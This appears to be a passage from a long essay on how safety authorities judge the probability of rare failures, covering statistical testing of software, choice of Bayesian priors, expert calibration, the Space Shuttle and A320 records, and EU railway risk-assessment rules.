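Testing is much more practical for a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as one that shuts down a reactor. The applicant can simulate emergencies one after another instead of waiting for them. To support a probability of failure on demand of one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 simulated demands without a failure. At ten minutes each, these take about three weeks. Supporting a figure of one in 10,000 would take about seven months. Rushby thinks random testing can just about reach the first figure and perhaps the second, and he reports that nuclear protection systems have traditionally relied on such testing.

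The applicant can therefore measure some useful safety figures. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), written twenty years after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed limit of one in 10,000 or 100,000. They had meant only that there is a limit to what each kind of evidence can support, and that this limit depends on the system and on how much testing the applicant can afford.

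But they also found that requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, had needed a probability of failure on demand of one in ten million. A newer design proposed for Britain needed one in a billion. Showing that a system meets this figure would take 57,000 years of ten-minute tests.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that faster computers have made it possible to simulate far more tests. But the simulator may be wrong, and so may the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each output was correct. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, the true upper bound on the failure rate is twice the calculated one. If it cannot detect one kind of failure, the tests put no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

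### The Airbus A320 and the choice of a prior

Airliners can accumulate far more hours of experience than any laboratory test, but only after an authority has approved them. The A320 depends on computers for its flight controls. When Britain approved it, Brian Perry of the Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software, according to *Design for Validation*. By 2013 the A320 family had flown 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, according to Rushby. That record lowers the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate to 3 in 100 million per hour, which is still 30 times the target.

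Rushby estimates that this record alone should give us about 50-50 confidence that the next 100 million hours will be free of failure. Littlewood and Strigini had already shown that any system that has run without failure has a one-half chance of running for as long again without failing.

The derivation starts from a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely. After n hours without failure, Bayes' rule gives the failure rate λ a probability density of n·e^(−λn). The chance of surviving another t hours at a known rate λ is e^(−λt). Its average over that density is n/(n + t), which is one half when t equals n.

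Other priors give different answers. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed one that weights each failure rate λ in proportion to 1/√λ, so low rates get more weight. Its advantage over a flat prior is that it leads to the same conclusions whether the analyst works with the failure rate or the average time between failures. A flat prior treats all rates as equally likely, which makes long times between failures very unlikely.

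Littlewood and Strigini's general formula covers both cases:

probability of surviving t more hours = ((b + n) ÷ (b + n + t))^a

Here a is roughly like the number of failures already seen, and b is like the number of hours in which they happened. The flat prior has a = 1 and b = 0, while Jeffreys' prior has a = ½ and b = 0. A more pessimistic person might start with a = 2 and b = 10 million, as if she had seen two catastrophic failures in 10 million hours on similar aircraft.

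| Prior | Survives the next 100 million hours | Survives the next billion hours | 95% upper bound, failures per 100 million hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0.50 | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| Jeffreys | 0.71 | 0.30 | 1.9 |
| Pessimistic | 0.27 | 0.01 | 4.3 |

All three people have seen the same flights. Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini point out in *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness* that someone who thinks the software may contain no dangerous fault could be much more confident.

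Neither the flat prior nor Jeffreys' prior is a neutral choice, because neither really represents knowing nothing. If the failure rate can't be higher than one per hour, then before any testing the flat prior gives the software one chance in a billion of meeting the aviation target, and Jeffreys' prior gives it about one in 32,000. An engineer who held either belief would have little reason to apply for approval. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the flat prior "rather unrealistic". They also tried giving equal weight to every order of magnitude of the rate, and found that the method then produces no usable prediction if there have been no failures.

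They therefore asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to be satisfied with a realistic test. In their example, the software should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but the test lasts only 1,000 hours. One observer had to start out about 46 per cent sure that the software would last a million hours in order to be 50 per cent sure after a test with no failures. An applicant who argues this way relies mostly on prior belief, even if the safety case describes 1,000 hours of testing.

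### Which past cases count

Besides choosing a prior, someone has to judge which past cases to count, as with the relay in the signal box. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building computerised flight controls, and if so, how similar. They knew of no convincing way to measure this similarity.

Suppose a company points out that its last eight products all met their safety targets. If the new product is of the same kind as the others, and we started with no idea of the company's success rate, the chance that it meets its target is (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 90 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would take 98 successes in a row. For software with extreme reliability targets, it is also hard to tell whether the earlier products succeeded.

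An American study led by Norman Rasmussen in 1975 put the median probability of a nuclear reactor's core melting at 5 in 100,000 per year of operation. The core at Three Mile Island melted after light-water reactors had run for only about 700 reactor-years. If Rasmussen's figure was right, the chance of a core melting that early was about 3.4 per cent. But *Science and Its Limits*, an essay on nuclear regulation from the 1980s, notes that the Three Mile Island reactor differed from the ones Rasmussen had studied, which in retrospect could explain most of the discrepancy.

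Light-water reactors then ran for another 1,500 reactor-years without a melt. An analyst who includes Three Mile Island counts one melt in 2,200 reactor-years, which gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 in 460 per year. An analyst who excludes it because the design was different counts none, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 730 per year. The bounds are fairly close, but excluding the accident changes the observed frequency from 1 in 2,200 per year to zero.

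The A320 has a similar problem, because airlines change its computers and software over time. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down, injuring ten people on board (AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*). Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data and that about 6,000 jets might need a fix (Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025)). The affected flight-control computers ran software version L104, and airlines had to go back to version L103+.

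The aircraft lost only a little altitude and landed safely, so the event adds no catastrophic failure to the record. But the fault could have led to elevator movements that exceeded the aircraft's structural limits, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025). An analyst has to decide how far the millions of hours flown with older versions apply to L104. It was also unclear at first whether the software was at fault. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, thought the L104 hardware might be more sensitive to radiation, or the software might react differently to corrupted data.

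### Whether the test matches the use

The failure-free rule assumes that the system will face the same conditions in service as in the test. Suppose a program always fails on one combination of inputs, which comes up once in ten million hours in the old use. A million hours of records will probably show no failure. But if that combination comes up once in 1,000 hours in the new use, the program will fail about nine times a year.

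Ladkin and Littlewood describe how this can happen. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The software then stops doing its normal job and displays internal data instead. The supplier's records usually leave this mode out, and a customer may not know it exists. If the customer's equipment occasionally produces the combination, the software will fail in service despite its excellent record.

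For this reason, they insist that the past and future patterns of inputs must be identical, not just similar. Taken literally, this rules out most operating systems, because the exact sequence of inputs between switching on and switching off rarely repeats. They mention a client who has 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and needs a failure rate below one in ten million. That is enough hours to support the claim mathematically, but they doubt that anyone could show that the inputs match.

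A reactor protection system comes much closer to meeting the condition. As Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, it responds over a short period and then returns to its starting state. Engineers still have to choose a realistic mix of simulated emergencies, and they can't copy that mix from records for emergencies that have never happened.

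Records can also omit conditions that nobody thought to include. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. If they had collected records only in places with good GPS reception, they wouldn't have found this dependence even in a very long history.

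### Whether failures are independent

Engineers often try to reach a very low failure rate by combining several less reliable parts. They can test each part separately, which takes much less time, and multiply the results. But multiplying is correct only if the parts fail independently.

Butler and Finelli considered three programs written by separate teams, with a voting device that accepts the majority answer. Each program runs once a second and fails on one run in a million. If the failures are independent, two or more programs fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the same failure rate is consistent with anything from no system failures to about one in 100 hours.

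John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same places.

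Experiments like this can expose dependence between the failures of fairly unreliable programs, but they can't establish that very reliable programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would have about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

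Using accident records also requires judgement. In 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. An analyst can count this as three core melts or as one accident, and a formula that assumes independent failures doesn't determine which count is right.

### What follows from this

The nuclear engineer George Apostolakis argued in *The Concept of Probability in Safety Assessments of Technological Systems* (1990) that probability is always a degree of belief. In his view, an expression such as e^(−λn) is a model of the world, and the analyst uses probabilities to express how much she knows about λ. Failure records and expert opinions are both evidence that can change her belief.

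If Apostolakis is right, an authority that asks for frequencies will still get subjective probabilities, and can only ask that they rest on better evidence. This fits the A320 example, where making a prediction requires a prior even with a record of 100 million hours.

Apostolakis's view conflicts with the way many people present and read risk figures. Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, says the standard model of technological risk analysis treats probabilities as objective frequencies or physical tendencies. When an authority limits dangerous failures to one per ten million hours, the figure seems to describe the system rather than anyone's opinion of it.

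De Finetti would have objected to that. According to *On a true value of risk* (Kozine, 2018), he rejected talk of "unknown probabilities" as meaningless. On his view, there is no true failure rate that the applicant's engineers could get right or wrong. Savage and others nevertheless found it useful to allow for uncertainty about a probability. A safety authority has good reason to side with them, because if its limit applied only to beliefs, it would have to specify whose beliefs counted.

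Kozine also discusses keeping a set of priors instead of choosing one, and reporting the range of results. For the A320, the flat prior and Jeffreys' prior give a range of 0.50 to 0.71 for the next 100 million hours. Adding the pessimist's prior widens it to 0.27 to 0.71. Someone still has to decide which priors belong in the set, but the range at least shows the authority how much the result depends on that decision.

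In *The Meaning of Probability in Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (1994), Stephen Watson treated safety analysis as a tool for argument rather than a way to discover the true risk. This suits the problems with the A320 record, because an assessor can ask which software versions the hours cover, whether pilots reported every failure and whether future flights will be similar, and the applicant can answer each question with evidence. But the authority must still approve or refuse, and two assessors who accept every step of an argument may disagree about whether it is strong enough.

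Others are less willing to accept a belief in place of a measurement. Aboura (2010), in *The Inapplicability of the Concept of Subjective Probability*, reports from engineering experience that the approach is still "a hard sell in practice". He argues that the choice of prior hardly matters if the data soon outweigh it, but that one has to doubt the whole method when there is little data.

The arithmetic supports him on the first point. After 100 failures in 10,000 hours, the flat prior and Jeffreys' prior give average failure rates that differ by about half a per cent. After no failures, they differ by a factor of two, however long the test. That difference is tolerable, since the FAA may accept a result within a factor of three of its target. The problem is serious when the test is thousands of times too short and a confident prior has to make up the shortfall, as with Littlewood and Strigini's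 million-hour software and almost any new flight-control system when it is approved.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini described practitioners, some of whom they respected, who wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults. These practitioners thought the numbers wasted resources and encouraged self-deception, and called for better engineering practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini replied that someone still has to judge which practices make accidents rarer, and that this is a judgement about probability.

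They count it as an advantage that a calculation can show, before a system enters service, how little reason there is for confidence in it. The authority can then refuse the system or set a less strict requirement, at least for its early years. Setting a less strict requirement means deciding openly how much risk the public should bear, instead of claiming more than the test results support.

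## How well do experts judge the probability of rare failures?

When tests are too short to show whether a system is safe enough, assessors must also rely on expert judgement. An engineer who has seen many faulty designs can often spot the flaw in a new one, and a test will usually show whether she was right. It is much harder to check whether she can tell a system that fails once in a billion hours from one that fails a hundred times as often.

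### Calibration

A person is well calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's calibration. If she gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on 300 days, it should rain on about 30 of them. If it rained on 60, her forecasts of 10 per cent were too low.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Strigini (1996) notes in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* that a weather forecaster could achieve good calibration by announcing the long-run average chance of rain every day. But poor calibration is a clear warning sign, and it soon becomes apparent when the events are common.

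An accident-free track record does not show that an expert judges the probability of rare failures well. Strigini imagines an expert who, over a career, has judged twenty products very unlikely to cause an accident in the next 50 years, and none has caused one so far. Suppose the expert put the rate at one accident per million years for each product. Even when all twenty have run for the full 50 years, they will have only 1,000 years of use between them. If the true rate is 100 times higher than the expert thought, there is still a 90 per cent chance that no accident has happened, so an expert who is wrong by a factor of 100 will usually have the same record as one who is right.

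### What an expert needs in order to learn

Strigini, a researcher in computer dependability, also asked how an engineer could acquire a reliable intuition for failure rates. The engineer must have seen a large, fair sample of similar cases and found out which of her judgements were right. The evidence in each case must also be informative enough about the outcome, because she can learn to make only weak predictions from weak evidence.

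Feedback is most clearly lacking for a claim of one failure in a billion hours. To judge such a claim, an engineer would need to have seen similar products that had convincingly achieved this rate, and even the A320's record is too short to show that. Even if she has worked on thirty flight-control systems, she doesn't know which of them met the target, so she can't have learned what a system that meets it looks like.

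Nobody can tell whether an expert's evidence predicts rare failures. For example, assessors are often more confident in a system if its development process was excellent. To learn how much a good process reduces an already extremely low failure rate, they would have to compare processes against failure rates that no one has measured.

The conditions are easier to meet for a system that fails about once a year, since an engineer may have watched dozens of such systems. But testing can also measure that failure rate, so the engineer's intuition is less necessary.

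Strigini also concludes that it is more reasonable to trust an expert who says a system will miss a very strict target, because she has probably seen projects miss such targets before. An approval authority therefore has better grounds for believing this expert than one who says the system will meet the target.

### Are engineers overconfident?

In a 1976 experiment that Strigini describes, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked expert engineers to predict how high an embankment could be built before it collapsed. The predictions fell into two clusters. The embankment collapsed at a height between the two, outside both groups' 95 per cent limits.

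A different experiment compared software engineers' beliefs with a log of their work. The engineers consistently thought they found more bugs by testing a program than by reading it, but the log recorded more bugs found by reading. Similarly, physicists have repeatedly corrected the accepted values of physical constants by more than their earlier error margins.

These examples don't establish how overconfident engineers usually are. Strigini took them from other people's work and says he favoured the pessimistic literature. Most controlled studies of judgement have used lay people, often psychology students. Strigini treats the results as counterexamples to the idea that we can trust expert intuition in general, which leaves open how good a particular expert is. Some researchers argue that people handle statistics fairly well if they can think in counts of events instead of probabilities.

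### Twelve experts and a nuclear computer system

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, put a realistic approval question to 12 experts from several European countries. All of them knew safety systems, and some had many years' experience developing and assessing them. They heard a 20-minute presentation about one safety function of a computer system, based on a case study from a European nuclear research project, and then judged its probability of failure on demand. They judged it three more times: after individually requesting more information, after seeing the answers to everyone's requests, and after discussing their decisions with each other.

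Three of the 12 experts doubted the system and gave it a very high failure probability. The group as a whole was about 90 per cent confident that the system reached integrity level 2 or better. An integrity level is a grade in a safety standard that sets how strictly engineers must develop and check a function. In the standard used here, level 2 means a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

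The group's average probability of failure was still 1 in 100, right at the limit, because the remaining 10 per cent of doubt is enough to raise the average that far. For example, an expert might give a 90 per cent chance that the system fails on 3 demands in 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance that it fails on 70 in 1,000. Her average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 70 = 9.7 failures per 1,000 demands, and 7 of those come from the case she thinks unlikely. Bloomfield and colleagues say this supports assessors' habit of treating a system as level 1 when the evidence points to level 2 but leaves doubts.

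The experiment shows that a quarter of a qualified panel can hold a very different view of the same system from the majority. An authority that consulted only one of these experts would have had a one-in-four chance of picking a doubter. Nobody knew the system's true failure probability, so the experiment can't show whether the doubters or the majority judged better.

### Seven teams and an ammonia store

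In approvals, experts more often work in teams and build their judgements into a risk model. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on the European project ASSURANCE, the source of Miller's story about the Danish institute and the chemical installation. Seven teams, including consultants, research institutes, a university and the British safety regulator, analysed the same ammonia store. They received the same documents, visited the site and could ask its staff questions. Six teams estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen, while the seventh counted the safety barriers instead.

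The teams disagreed most about the arm that connects a road tanker to the plant. One expected it to break or come loose about once in 270 years, and another about once in 6.7 million years. In the project's final summary, the highest estimate is 6 to 14,000 times the lowest, depending on the accident, with a median ratio of 44.

Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about the plant rather than different judgments of probability. For one pipe, a team assumed a length of 5 metres where others assumed 500 to 1,500. For another, one team assumed 20 hours of use a year while others assumed constant use, which alone changes the result by a factor of about 440. An assessor can settle such questions by asking the plant's operators. But the teams also took different failure rates from the same data source because they disagreed about which entry was relevant, and measuring the plant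 can't resolve that disagreement.

Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that an earlier exercise, in which 11 teams assessed major hazards between 1988 and 1990, also produced very large differences. Its organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. Lauridsen and colleagues mention another European exercise, on the reliability of systems, in which the error ranges that individual teams gave were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. The teams had therefore underestimated how far a competent colleague's answer might be from their own.

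The teams agreed much better on which accidents were more likely than others. All six that calculated frequencies put the sudden rupture of a road tanker's tank among the least likely. A plant manager deciding what to fix first could use such a ranking with some confidence, but an authority with a fixed limit needs the frequencies themselves.

*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) uses exercises of this kind to reject the claim that risk assessments are accurate enough to compare with a limit. If different teams get very different results for the same plant, at most a few of them can be close to the truth. In the exercises reviewed, results commonly differed by more than a factor of 1,000, and some differed by a factor of a million. Rae and colleagues compare these differences with the margins that approvals depend on. For example, an aircraft system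 with a limit of one dangerous fault per million hours and an estimate of 0.8 meets the limit only if the estimate is less than 0.2 too low.

An authority could reduce the spread in the teams' estimates by prescribing the method, the data source and the pipe lengths. The teams would then agree, but their agreement would no longer be evidence of accuracy, because they could all share the authority's mistakes.

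### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews. Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia broke up during its return in 2003. The Shuttle is a rare case in which experts had given very different probabilities of disaster and there were enough flights to compare their estimates with the outcomes.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

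The 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident did little to settle this disagreement. By Bayes' rule, they shifted the odds towards the managers' estimate by a factor of only 1.3. The loss of the 25th flight shifted the odds towards the engineers' estimate by a factor of 1,000. The table shows the probability of the final record under each estimate, assuming the risk was the same on every flight.

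| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Engineers before Challenger | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| 1995 analysis, lower end | 1 in 230 | 12% |
| 1995 analysis, upper end | 1 in 76 | 53% |

The 1995 figures come from the first attempt at a comprehensive risk analysis of a whole Shuttle mission, which Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) describe in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*. It used probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and combine the probabilities of their steps. In Shuttle studies before 1986, NASA required analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data. Those experts put the chance of a booster rocket failing at 1 in 100,000 per flight, without formal analysis. As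 a result, the early studies put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about one in several thousand.

Better evidence was available at the time. The range safety officer, whose job was to protect people on the ground during launches, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. After allowing for early design errors and special care with parts, Feynman thought a rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible but 1 in 1,000 probably was not. Of the 270 boosters the Shuttle flew, one failed and destroyed the Challenger.

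Poor judgement may not fully explain the managers' figure. Feynman suspected that NASA exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability, whether to its own staff or to outsiders, and an applicant for safety approval has a similar incentive to exaggerate. But he also described a mistake that people can make in good faith. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the boosters' rubber seals to at most a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Officials had plenty of feedback from these flights, but they took it as evidence of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all, so the damage was a warning.

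The engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines, those at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 per flight, those at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Managers again said 1 in 100,000. Neither accident began in the main engines, so they have a perfect record if we count only lost Shuttles. The chance of such a record was 64 per cent if Marshall's figure was right and 99.9 per cent if the managers' was. Thirty years of flights therefore settled the dispute about the Shuttle as a whole, but not most of the dispute about its engines.

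Later analysts used experience from the whole programme to estimate the risk at each stage. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, but fell by almost a factor of ten over the whole programme, mainly after the accidents had revealed its sources. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) report in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that this analysis put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. If so, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about eight.

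The hindsight figure of 1 in 12 is also a model's output, and people tend to see past events as more predictable than they were. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, the chance of the first 24 flights all ending safely would have been only 12 per cent. This is a reason not to treat the figure as the true risk, although 12 per cent is not low enough to refute it.

### Better questions and weighted experts

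Defenders of expert judgement can reply that many of these failures come from how the experts were asked. The booster experts guessed a single failure probability for a complicated system. Paté-Cornell and Dillon conclude that such a guess is unlikely to be accurate when analysts could break the system into parts and study those. Early Shuttle studies that relied on the guesses underestimated the risk by a factor of ten or more, given the final failure rate of about 1 in 68. The 1995 analysis, which studied the parts, came much closer with a range of 1 in 76 to 1 in 230, but by then the analysts also knew about Challenger.

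Near misses, such as damaged seals, can also help experts judge the probability of a disaster they have never seen. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a study by Kaplan, which showed that a Bayesian analysis of the Shuttle's near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher failure probability.

The wording of a question also affects the answer, even when two wordings are equivalent in theory. An engineer asked for the failure rate that she is 95 per cent sure the system won't exceed tends to start from her best guess and adjust it too little. Strigini reports that people usually give a wider range of values if the interviewer names a rate and asks how likely the system is to exceed it.

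People find counts easier to reason about than probabilities. Suppose 10 of 1,000 welds have cracks, and an inspection flags 9 of the cracked welds and 99 of the 990 sound ones. It is easy to see that only 9 of the 108 flagged welds, about 8 per cent, have cracks. People who are told instead that the inspection catches 90 per cent of cracks and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of sound welds often guess far higher, because they forget how few welds are cracked. Strigini cautions that remedies such as using counts come mostly from laboratory experiments and might not work in a given case.

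When several experts disagree, an analyst can give more weight to those who have shown better judgement. In a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, each expert first answers "seed" questions from her own field, giving a range for each. The analyst, who knows the answers or will soon know them, scores how well calibrated and how narrow the ranges are, then uses the scores to weight the experts' answers to the questions of interest.

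For example, suppose two engineers each give 90 per cent ranges for 20 seed questions. The first engineer's ranges contain the true value 18 times, the expected number, but the second's contain it only 12 times. A well-calibrated person would score 12 or fewer about once in 2,400 attempts, so the second engineer would get little or no weight. To test whether weighting helps, the analyst can calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and compare the weighted average with a simple average on the rest.

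Scoring experts on seed questions answers part of the objection to subjective probabilities in approval. The assessor can ask for an engineer's score instead of trusting her confidence. Scoring also makes it harder for an applicant to pick only the experts who give convenient answers, provided that the applicant doesn't also choose the seed questions.

Rae and colleagues propose that assessors check the analysis itself for flaws, which they sort into levels. At the lowest level, the record is too incomplete for anyone to reconstruct the work. At the next, errors dominate the result, as when the analysts ignored human mistakes or the result suspiciously matches the target exactly. Careless questioning of experts belongs to a third level, where flaws may distort the result but are unlikely to dominate it. They call the scheme a hypothesis that still needs testing, and think that risk assessment,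 done well, probably helps people design safer systems even if its final number is wrong.

Structured methods can still give implausible answers. *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, by Pasman and Rogers, describes Graydon and Holloway's review of 12 techniques for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway found an example for each technique in which it gave an implausible result.

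### From common events to rare ones

Seed questions need known answers, so they mostly concern things that happen fairly often. Strigini suggests testing experts on these easier tasks as a minimum requirement. If an engineer misjudges common failures, the assessor has reason to distrust her estimates for rare ones, but a good score doesn't show that she can judge rare failures well. Rae and colleagues found a few studies that compared risk estimates directly with outcomes, but these also dealt with frequent events, typically subsystem failures.

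With twenty questions, an analyst can detect that an expert's ranges miss the truth 40 per cent of the time instead of the intended 10. To check whether events the expert gives a 1 in 1,000 chance happen that rarely, the analyst would need thousands of such judgements with known outcomes.

When experts' estimates are far apart, the result also depends heavily on how they are weighted. In the signalling example, where the assessor's estimate was 100 times the engineers', a weighted average would meet the limit only if the engineers had about 99 per cent of the weight. A good score on questions about common relay failures is weak evidence for giving the assessor so little weight.

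Experts can instead judge the failure rates of parts, which are often high enough to check, and use a model to combine them. The model will then omit whatever the experts did not think of. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the size of this omission by comparing a system's actual early risk with the risk from causes that its engineers already understood. Just before the Challenger accident, the Space Shuttle's actual risk was about 5 times what a detailed analysis would have shown. The ratio was about 10 for the first flights of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about 3 for the American Atlas. For the Delta rocket, the two risks were almost equal. Its designers had started from an older rocket, the Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. This suggests that experts judge risk better for a modified version of a familiar system than for a new one.

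Expert estimates of a much rarer event, a nuclear core melt, can be roughly checked against the accident record. The Rasmussen study, which relied partly on expert judgement, put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with core melts worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000, four times the predicted rate. Three accidents are a small sample, but if the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been only 4 per cent. Benjamin and colleagues think only Fukushima came from a kind of risk that analysts had already recognised, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the predicted rate. The experts seem to have been fairly accurate about the kinds of accident they considered, but to have missed others.

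An error of a factor of four is small compared with the disagreements over the ammonia store. But it took decades of reactor operation to find the error, and the check includes reactor designs that the American study did not cover.

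## How do approval rules work without stated degrees of belief?

Neither tests nor experts can reliably show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, yet authorities regularly approve systems with such targets. They can do this because approval rules mostly require an assessor to check whether the applicant followed a recognised rule or copied a system with a good record, and whether its engineers used the methods that a standard prescribes. She can check these things without putting a number on her own belief.

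### Following a code of practice

The European Commission's regulation on railway risk assessment lets an applicant control a hazard by following a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard if applied correctly. Suppose the train operator's new signalling needs metal equipment cabinets beside an electrified line. If a live overhead wire fell on a cabinet, a technician who touched it could be electrocuted. A railway standard prescribes how to earth such equipment, so the applicant follows it and enters it in the hazard record as a safety requirement. The risk then counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis.

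The assessor has to believe that the railway industry widely recognises the standard, that it deals with this hazard and that the applicant has applied it properly. Successful use in similar cases is enough to show that the standard is relevant. She doesn't need to estimate how many technicians die each year beside properly earthed cabinets. The people who wrote the standard had to judge that the earthing it requires was good enough, but they made that judgement once, for every railway that uses the standard.

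An applicant can also use a code from outside the railway industry if it can justify the choice to the assessor. If it departs from a code, for example by using a thinner earthing cable, it must show that its alternative is at least as safe. When codes cover every hazard, the applicant only has to identify the hazards, document which codes it used and submit the work for independent assessment.

### Copying an accepted system

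Suppose the operator wants an automatic controller for a level crossing on a branch line, and the same model already works at 200 other crossings. The applicant can use the existing controllers as a reference system if they have proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. The new controller must also have similar functions and connections to other equipment, and work in similar operating conditions and surroundings.

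Here the assessor must believe that the crossings are alike in the ways that affect safety. If trains on the branch line run faster than at the other crossings, the applicant must show that the new installation is still at least as safe, or add further measures. As with the relay in the signal box, someone has to choose which past cases are relevant, and the regulation does not further define "similar".

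A comparison can succeed on evidence that would be too weak to meet a numerical target. If the 200 controllers have worked for five years without a dangerous failure, they have run for about 8.8 million hours, and the 95 per cent upper bound on their rate of dangerous failures is about 3.4 per ten million hours. This is more than three times the European target for an electronic function whose failure could kill one person, but the target applies only if the applicant chooses to estimate the risk. An assessor who accepts the comparison agrees that the new crossing is as safe as the existing ones, but does not have to say how safe they are.

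### Estimating the risk

If no code or reference system covers a hazard, the applicant must estimate the risk explicitly, in numbers, words or both. The 2009 version of the regulation had a single numerical criterion for technical systems, one failure per billion hours, according to *CSM RA Summary of essentials* (2020). A 2015 amendment added a second criterion of one failure per ten million hours. The European Commission also renamed the criteria "harmonised design targets" to distinguish accepting a technical system from accepting the overall risk on a railway.

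The new figure applies if a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one. The stricter figure applies to disasters with several deaths. "Directly" means nothing else has to fail first.

Suppose a new door computer could open a train's doors on the wrong side between stations. Under the regulation, the target failure rate depends on the "most credible" unsafe consequence. The target is one failure per ten million hours if the applicant expects one passenger to fall out, and one per billion hours if it expects several to fall from a crowded train. Someone's view of how crowded the train will be can therefore change the target by a factor of a hundred, without anyone writing down a probability.

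The applicant may also argue for a looser target by relying on a barrier, a safeguard outside the system. If a separate lock keeps the doors shut in 99 cases out of 100, the door computer could fail once per 100,000 hours and the passengers would be as safe as before. Tests can support the 99-in-100 figure for a lock. If the barrier is a guard who is supposed to notice the open doors, the figure is more likely to be someone's estimate of how an attentive person behaves.

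An explicit estimate must be accurate enough to support a decision, and minor changes in its assumptions must not lead to significantly different safety requirements. The estimates for the ammonia store would have had difficulty meeting these conditions, because they depended heavily on which entry an analyst picked from a data source. Applying the two targets also takes detailed guidance. *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets* (2017), from the European Union Agency for Railways, is 139 pages long.

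### How applicants use the railway rules

Most changes to the railway do not go through this procedure, because applicants seldom class them as significant. In *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) report for the European agency that applicants class fewer than 5 per cent of changes as significant. The figure comes from a 2017 survey with few respondents, but the agency thinks the survey's conclusions still mostly hold.

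Applicants often concentrate on arguing that a change is not significant, partly because an independent assessment takes time and money. Michiels and Spanhoff point out that a proper argument of this kind already requires a risk assessment. No independent assessor has to read that assessment, so for most changes the applicant's own expert judgement decides the matter.

CER, an association of European railway companies, complained to the agency that assessors often report on whether the applicant applied the method correctly and say too little about the results. It suggested that assessors may want to avoid responsibility for the outcome. CER's members pay for these reports, so it has an interest in getting more from them, but it is also asking for more scrutiny of its members' own risk estimates.

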